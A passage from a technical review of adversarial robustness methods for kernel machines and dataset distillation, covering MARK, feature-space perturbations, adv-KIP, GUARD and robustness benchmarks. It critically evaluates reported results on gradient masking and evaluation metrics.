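Each training image now has a number αᵢ and a list βᵢ of d numbers. To first order, the two terms together equal αᵢ k(x, xᵢ + βᵢ/αᵢ), so the extra term in effect moves the training image. With 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, the model has about 47 million coefficients instead of 60,000.

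The factor |L′| makes the problem non-convex, so Yadav and colleagues replace it with its maximum value, which is 1 for the logistic loss. This penalises steep gradients even at images the model already classifies confidently. For example, at a lead of 3, |L′| is 0.047, so the penalty is 21 times as large as the first-order estimate.

To train the model, they store one perturbation for each training image. At every step they update αᵢ as in ordinary logistic regression and use the stored perturbation to update βᵢ. They then move the perturbation along the gradient of f and clip it to [−ε, ε]. This last update resembles a PGD step, but the perturbation carries over from one step to the next instead of being reset.

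### The MARK algorithm

With ten classes, each image would need a separate βᵢ for every class, or about 471 million coefficients. Yadav and colleagues prove that the first-order problem has a solution in which all classes share one direction θᵢ for each image, and only its weight differs between classes. This reduces the total to about 48 million. Their algorithm, Multiclass Adversarially Robust Kernel machines (MARK), lets the directions differ between classes during training, but every epoch or two it replaces the model with an approximation of the nearest model with shared directions.

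MARK was tested with a Gaussian kernel on FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, using training budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 24/255. It made kernel logistic regression more robust on all three datasets. When robustness was measured by the estimated smallest change that fools a model on individual images, the adversarially trained kernel machine was the most robust model compared, ahead of the adversarially trained networks. But on FashionMNIST it had the lowest clean accuracy of all the models, which may be partly due to the exaggerated penalty.

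The first-order approximation is doubtful at the larger budgets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 784 pixels by 24/255 moves an image by a distance of 2.6, which exceeds the kernel's length scale of 2. The gradient of a Gaussian kernel can change completely over such a distance, so the penalty may poorly estimate the effect of a real attack.

MARK also trains very slowly, taking about 24 hours on FashionMNIST, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression and 12 minutes for the adversarially trained LeNet. It cannot use the Laplacian kernel, which gave the most convincing results in standard training, because the method requires a kernel that is twice differentiable everywhere and the Laplacian is not differentiable at the training points.

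### Perturbing the features

A much cheaper method is to let the attacker alter the features Φ(x) instead of the image. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, add a vector u of length at most ρ to Φ(x). The prediction is linear in the features, so the worst case for the squared error has an exact formula:

max (y − f(x) − f · u)² = (|y − f(x)| + ρ‖f‖)².

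The attacker's best perturbation is along f, in the direction that pushes the prediction further from the label. The resulting loss depends on f only through its norm and its values at the training points, so the representer theorem applies again and the solution has one weight for each training point.

Ribeiro and colleagues solve the problem by repeated kernel ridge regression. After each fit, they compute the errors rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ), then reset each example's weight to 1 + ρ‖f‖/|rᵢ| and the ridge penalty to ρ² + ρ · (average |rᵢ|)/‖f‖. The penalty rises when the errors are large, so the method adapts to noisy data without an estimate of the noise level.

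Robustness in feature space also protects against input changes that move Φ(x) by no more than ρ. For the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, the distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x + δ) is √(2 − 2k(x, x + δ)). With a Gaussian kernel, σ = 2 and 784 pixels between 0 and 1, changing every pixel by 8/255 moves Φ(x) by about 0.43. But the attacker in this formulation can also reach points in feature space that correspond to no image. Yadav and colleagues criticise earlier feature-space methods as too conservative for a similar reason.

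The gains come from regression, not image classification. On Abalone, a small dataset about shellfish, Ribeiro and colleagues measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse:

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack, 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature perturbations, ρ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
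| Feature perturbations, ρ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input perturbations, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

With ρ = 0.01, the model becomes considerably more robust and loses almost no performance on clean data. Raising ρ to 0.1 further improves robustness to the ℓ∞ attack but reduces the clean R² by about a third.

Training on perturbed inputs hardly improved on ridge regression, even though it targets the attack directly. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that their formulation, which perturbs features instead, is easier to optimise. If so, the difference between the two methods is due more to poor optimisation of the input-space problem than to an advantage of perturbing features. They leave classification to future work and suggest extending the method to infinitely wide networks through the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

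## Training sets distilled for robustness

Adversarial training is expensive, and it has to start again for every new network. If networks are fragile partly because their training images contain fragile patterns, it might be cheaper to remove those patterns once. Anyone could then train any network on the new images in the standard way and get a robust model. Tsilivis and colleagues write this aim as

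minimise over D: E[ max L(f(x + δ; D), y) ] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where f(·; D) is the model that standard training produces from the training set D. Adversarial training has the same inner maximum but adjusts the model's weights instead of the data. Since adversarial examples often transfer between models, they hoped that a robust training set would too.

Searching for such a set is a form of dataset distillation, which optimises a training set, usually a small one, so that models trained on it perform as intended. Robust knowledge distillation trains a student network to copy the outputs of a robust teacher network, whereas a robust dataset should work without a teacher. *BEARD* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) credits robust knowledge distillation to Goldblum and colleagues, who showed that a student can acquire robustness from its teacher.

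### Kernel Inducing Points

To find out how good a training set is for a neural network, one has to train a network on it. Improving the set then means working out how each pixel affected the whole training run. Kernel regression avoids this because a formula gives the trained model directly. Nguyen and colleagues used the formula in an algorithm called Kernel Inducing Points (KIP), which minimises

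‖Y_T − K(X_T, X_S) K(X_S, X_S)⁻¹ Y_S‖₂.

Here X_S and Y_S are the images and labels of the set being optimised, and X_T and Y_T are real images and labels that stand in for test data. The product after the minus sign is the prediction of a kernel machine that fits X_S exactly. Gradient descent can therefore change the pixels of X_S and the labels Y_S to make this prediction more accurate. With a neural tangent kernel (NTK), the resulting sets also work well for training ordinary networks.

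KIP does not make models robust. Tsilivis and colleagues used KIP's distilled sets as a baseline, and NTKs trained on them had at most 2.5% accuracy under FGSM.

Suppose a typical input from the positive class has one strong feature with value 1 and 100 faint features with value 0.1. With the linear kernel x · x′ and a single training point s with label +1, the prediction is x · s / ‖s‖². If s is a copy of the typical input, the strong feature has a weight of 0.5 and each faint feature has a weight of 0.05. The typical input scores 1, but an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.2 can lower the score by 0.2 × (0.5 + 100 × 0.05) = 1.1, to −0.1.

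If the faint features of s are set to zero, the strong feature has a weight of 1 and the typical input still scores 1, but the same attack lowers the score by only 0.2. The KIP loss on the typical input is zero with or without the faint features, so minimising it does not favour removing them.

### Adding an attack to the objective

Tsilivis and colleagues changed the objective so that it measures the error on attacked images. Their algorithm, adv-KIP, works as follows:

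1. Draw a starting set S from the original training data, with equal numbers of images from each class.
2. Draw a set T of real images, also from the training data.
3. Fit the kernel machine to S and attack every image in T with PGD.
4. Measure the kernel machine's loss on the attacked images, using their true labels, and take a gradient step that changes the images and labels in S to lower this loss.
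5. Return to step 2, and stop when robust accuracy on separate validation images no longer rises.

The attacked images are used only to measure how good S is and are never added to it. The gradient in step 4 runs through the matrix inverse, so it accounts for how the kernel machine would change if it were fitted to the new S. Labels that are optimised no longer have to consist of a 1 and nine 0s.

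In the main experiments, S contained up to 40,000 images and T contained 10,000. S can be smaller than the original data, although the aim was robustness rather than a small training set. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding images beyond a certain number brought less and less improvement.

### Results for the kernels

When trained on 40,000 optimised MNIST images, the three-layer fully connected NTK had 97.67% clean accuracy and 42.94% accuracy under ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.3. When trained on the original images, it had 0.07% accuracy under attack. The optimised images still looked much like the original digits.

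Other kernels also improved under attack:

| Test data and budget | Kernel | Images in S | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | convolutional, 3 layers | 5,000 | 96.31% | 94.82% | 76.62% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | fully connected, 7 layers | 30,000 | 97.21% | 67.04% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | fully connected, 2 layers | 40,000 | 59.65% | 20.49% | 20.37% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | fully connected, 3 layers | 40,000 | 60.14% | 36.44% | 36.30% |
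| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 1.0 | fully connected, 3 layers | 40,000 | 59.84% | 29.90% | 29.63% |

These figures could be much too high. Tsilivis and colleagues tested with the same PGD settings they had used to optimise the images, and they did not run AutoAttack on the kernels. For the convolutional kernel, replacing FGSM's single step with ten PGD steps lowered accuracy by 18 points, so a stronger attack might lower it further.

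They also found that the kernel machine's average gradient shrank as adv-KIP changed the CIFAR-10 images. This could mean that the model became more robust or that it started to mask its gradients. Kernel regression normally fits scores of 0 and 1, which are unlikely to saturate the softmax, but optimised labels can be larger, which makes saturation more likely. Running Square Attack and an attack with the DLR loss on these kernels would help show how much of the improvement is real.

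### Results for ordinary networks

To test the optimised sets on finite networks, Tsilivis and colleagues first trained fully connected networks with 1,024 units per layer. On CIFAR-10, a three-layer network had 39.15% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, slightly more than its kernel had under its own PGD test. But the network's clean accuracy was 46.33%, about 14 points lower than the kernel's. On MNIST, a seven-layer network had 40.70% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, compared with 50.34% for its kernel under ten. These results don't support their statement that the networks matched or exceeded the kernels in all cases.

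Convolutional networks did far better under PGD attacks, although the training images were optimised with a fully connected kernel. The table compares standard training on the optimised CIFAR-10 set with adversarial training on the original images, at a perturbation size of 8/255. "Simple CNN" is a network with three convolutional layers.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
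|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | standard, adv-KIP images | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% |
| Simple CNN | adversarial | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | standard, adv-KIP images | 68.87% | 49.06% | 0.89% |
| AlexNet | adversarial | 44.35% | 24.41% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | standard, adv-KIP images | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% |
| VGG11 | adversarial | 69.69% | 24.88% | 24.09% |
| ResNet-20 | standard, adv-KIP images | 81.53% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
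| ResNet-20 | adversarial | 73.95% | 39.17% | 35.35% |

AutoAttack shows that the simple CNN has no robustness, although under PGD it seems more than twice as robust as the same network after adversarial training. On MNIST, its accuracy fell from 97.17% under PGD to 0.00% under AutoAttack, while an adversarially trained network kept 88.77%.

Among the attacks in AutoAttack, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left the simple CNN for CIFAR-10 with 66.33% accuracy. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and FAB each left it with 0.00%, and Square Attack left it with 0.03%. Only the attack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy failed, so the network's apparent robustness is due to gradient masking.

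ResNet-20 was the exception and failed even under PGD. Tsilivis and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that the network learns features very different from those used by a fully connected kernel.

Some networks kept some accuracy under smaller attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, half the usual one, VGG11 had 31.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the simple CNN had only 7.48%. At 4/255 in ℓ∞, the best result was 6.20%. There are no matching figures for the same networks trained on the original images, so it isn't clear whether the optimised set helped against these smaller attacks.

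### The robustified dataset

Ilyas and colleagues' "robustified" dataset had seemed to show that ordinary training on altered images can produce some robustness. They made it in this way:

1. Take an adversarially trained network and let g(x) be the output of its second-to-last layer for an image x.
2. For each training image x, start from another image chosen at random.
3. Change the pixels of that image by gradient descent until its output from that layer is close to g(x).
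4. Save the result with the label of x.

The starting image is unrelated to the label, so any fragile patterns already in it should not help predict the label. The changes come from a robust network, so they should mostly add robust features. Ilyas and colleagues therefore took the new networks' resistance to gradient attacks as evidence that fragility comes from the data.

Tsilivis and colleagues tested this claim with AutoAttack. They made their own version of the dataset from a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks, because the released version came from a network trained against ℓ2 attacks. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

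| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% |
| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% |
| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% |
| ResNet-20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% |

The released dataset did little better. Even with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the simple CNN's accuracy fell from 63.73% under PGD to 0.47% under AutoAttack. VGG11 had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 6.94%, which rose to 26.33% when the budget was halved.

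This undermines the claim that removing non-robust features from the images is enough to make standard training robust, but not the claim that useful non-robust features exist. The main evidence for those features is the experiment with images whose labels look wrong, which measured clean accuracy, and gradient masking cannot affect clean accuracy.

The result also fits the theory that gradient descent tends to find fragile solutions. Even if every image contained mainly robust features, a network could still combine them in a fragile way. Alternatively, the distillation process may leave faint traces in the images that predict the label, and new networks may learn to use them.

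### Overconfidence

Networks trained on either kind of dataset become extremely confident about nearly every test image, including those they get wrong. Tsilivis and colleagues followed a simple CNN during training and found that both the loss and its gradient shrank towards zero on the test images it classified correctly, but kept growing on the others.

PGD has to perturb correctly classified images until the network misclassifies them, but on those images the cross-entropy loss was saturated and gave PGD almost no gradient to follow. Small perturbations may still be enough to cause misclassification, as the attacks with other losses show.

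The timing also points to overconfidence. With the adv-KIP images, clean accuracy rose quickly, but accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 epochs, when the training loss had reached zero. A simple explanation is that the network's scores kept growing after it had fitted the images, until PGD stopped working. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the delay could instead occur because adv-KIP uses the formula for a fully trained network, but the accuracy curves looked very similar with the robustified dataset, which doesn't use that formula.

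The way they chose models may have made the problem worse. They tried several learning rates and kept the model with the highest accuracy under PGD on validation images, which favours networks with masked gradients as much as robust ones.

In adversarially trained networks, by contrast, the loss fell on both correctly and wrongly classified images, and confidence was lower than accuracy justified. A simple confidence check would therefore have given a warning here, although low confidence alone doesn't prove that a network is robust.

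Changing the losses in adv-KIP did not make the trained networks robust. One version attacked the kernel machine using the DLR loss. Another updated the dataset using TRADES, which adds a penalty for differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images. Networks trained on the resulting sets still had at most 3.58% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

It remains unclear why gradient attacks can produce robust models when used to train a network's weights but not when used to choose its training data. One relevant difference is that adversarial training attacks the network it is updating at every step. Adv-KIP instead attacks a kernel machine, and the network later trained on the resulting data is not checked for new weaknesses during training.

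### Penalising curvature

More recent work mostly looks for small training sets that also give some robustness. *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from SRe²L, a distillation method that trains a network on the real data, uses that network to create a few images per class, and gives those images soft labels, which are probabilities for all the classes.

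Adversarial training in the first step worked badly. With ten images per class on ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 42.42% to 12.81%. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 4.99% to 9.96%, which is no better than always guessing the same class.

Their own method, GUARD, instead penalises curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as the image changes. To second order, an ℓ2 attack of size ρ raises the loss by at most

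ρ‖∇L‖ + ½ρ²λ₁,

where λ₁ is the largest curvature in any direction. Xue and colleagues drop the first term, arguing that the gradient should be small if the loss is convex and the distilled set is good. They then add this penalty to the training loss of the first network:

λ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²,

where z is a vector of length 1 along the gradient, h = 3 and λ = 100. It compares the gradient at two points, which is much cheaper than running a full attack.

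Dropping the gradient term is questionable, because a network's loss is generally not convex and the curvature term shrinks faster than the gradient term as attacks get smaller. In the experiments, however, penalising curvature worked better than penalising the gradient. With ten images per class, accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.69% with the curvature penalty and at most 16.87% with the gradient penalty.

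These ImageNette results use AutoAttack at ε = 1/255. MTT is a distillation method that makes training on the small set follow the same path as training on the real data.

| Images per class | SRe²L, clean | SRe²L, AutoAttack | GUARD, clean | GUARD, AutoAttack | MTT, clean | MTT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.42% | 4.99% | 57.93% | 19.69% | 58.43% | 33.72% |
| 50 | 80.15% | 12.91% | 80.86% | 42.47% | 59.69% | 35.46% |
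| 100 | 85.83% | 17.93% | 83.39% | 64.84% | 64.33% | 39.46% |

GUARD remains more accurate than SRe²L under AutoAttack, but the attack can change each pixel by only one brightness step, a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet. On the full ImageNet with 50 images per class, GUARD raised accuracy under the same attack only from 0.47% to 7.03%. MTT is well ahead of GUARD with ten images per class, contrary to Xue and colleagues' claim that GUARD consistently beats it. That comparison is uncertain, though, because the MTT results come from a different network architecture.

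The GUARD evaluation also used PGD with 100 steps, Square Attack, a Carlini–Wagner attack and an iterative version of FGSM with momentum. Some of the results look unreliable. With 100 images per class, GUARD has 57.50% accuracy under PGD but 64.84% under AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy is at most 57.50%. In one CIFAR-10 test, accuracy is 30.95% on clean images and 46.88% under PGD. True robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong or come from a different test.

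The soft labels may also explain part of GUARD's gain. In SRe²L, the network trained in the first step produces these labels, so a model trained on the small set partly learns to copy that network. If GUARD makes the first network more robust, some of the gain could come from this knowledge distillation rather than from the images. Training on the same images with ordinary labels would test this.

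### Benchmarks for distilled sets

Two benchmarks from 2024 report that even ordinary distillation improves robustness. *DD-RobustBench* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on distilled sets with models trained on the full data, using FGSM, PGD, a Carlini–Wagner attack and two newer gradient attacks at 2/255. It found that distilled sets generally give more robust models, and that smaller sets often do better than larger ones.

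The absolute differences can be small, however. On ImageNette, a model trained on ten MTT images per class had 23.60% accuracy under PGD, compared with 20.40% for a model trained on the full dataset. On ImageWoof, which has ten dog breeds, the figures were 4.00% and 0.60%. Both are below the 10% or so that always guessing the same breed would give, so neither model is usefully robust. Distillation also lowered clean accuracy on ImageWoof from 67.20% to 38.00%.

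The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses raw scores, gave results close to those of PGD on both datasets. This makes the kind of saturation that spoiled the adv-KIP results less likely. The comparisons did not include AutoAttack, so whether the small gains would hold against it is unknown.

BEARD does include AutoAttack, along with FGSM, PGD, a Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which looks for a small change that alters the prediction. Most of its attacks have a budget of 8/255. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on distilled sets were more robust than those trained on full datasets, but their main measure combines all the attacks:

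100 × (1 − average attack success rate / highest attack success rate).

Averaging over attacks can make a fragile model look robust. If one attack succeeds on every image and another on only 30% of them, the average success rate is 65% and the score is 35, even though the model's robust accuracy is zero. The best methods on BEARD's CIFAR-10 leaderboard score about 33 to 37. We can't tell from these scores how much accuracy is left under AutoAttack alone.

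The benchmark's overall ranking also favors models that take longer to attack, which robust accuracy does not measure, so a method can rank above another that has a higher robustness score. The first-place method has a robustness score of 33.03, while the third-place method has 36.53.

A less accurate model also has an advantage because Zhou and colleagues define the success rate as the share of all images that the model gets right before the attack and wrong after it. For a model with 30% clean accuracy, this can't exceed 30%, however fragile the model is. Dividing by the highest success rate may reduce this effect, but it makes their finding that smaller distilled sets are more robust harder to interpret.

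### Work from 2025 and 2026

*The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey, still describes adversarial robustness as relatively underexplored. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) combines MTT with adversarial training. The method records how a network's weights change during adversarial training, then optimises a small dataset so that ordinary training on it changes the weights in a similar way. The paper reports better robustness with competitive clean accuracy, but its abstract doesn't name an attack or a perturbation budget. Given the adv-KIP results, such a claim is convincing only if it holds under AutoAttack.

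Matching the path of adversarial training imitates a robust network more directly than optimising images for a kernel does. It could still fail if a new network has different starting weights or a different architecture, because the same images might then lead it to a fragile solution.

*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) follows DD-RobustBench's protocol and tests distilled sets under AutoAttack and five other attacks with a budget of 2/255. In its baseline results, ordinary distillation provides little robustness. With 50 MTT images per class, accuracy under PGD is 20.6% on ImageNette, 2.8% on a set of cat breeds and other felines, and 1.8% on ImageWoof.
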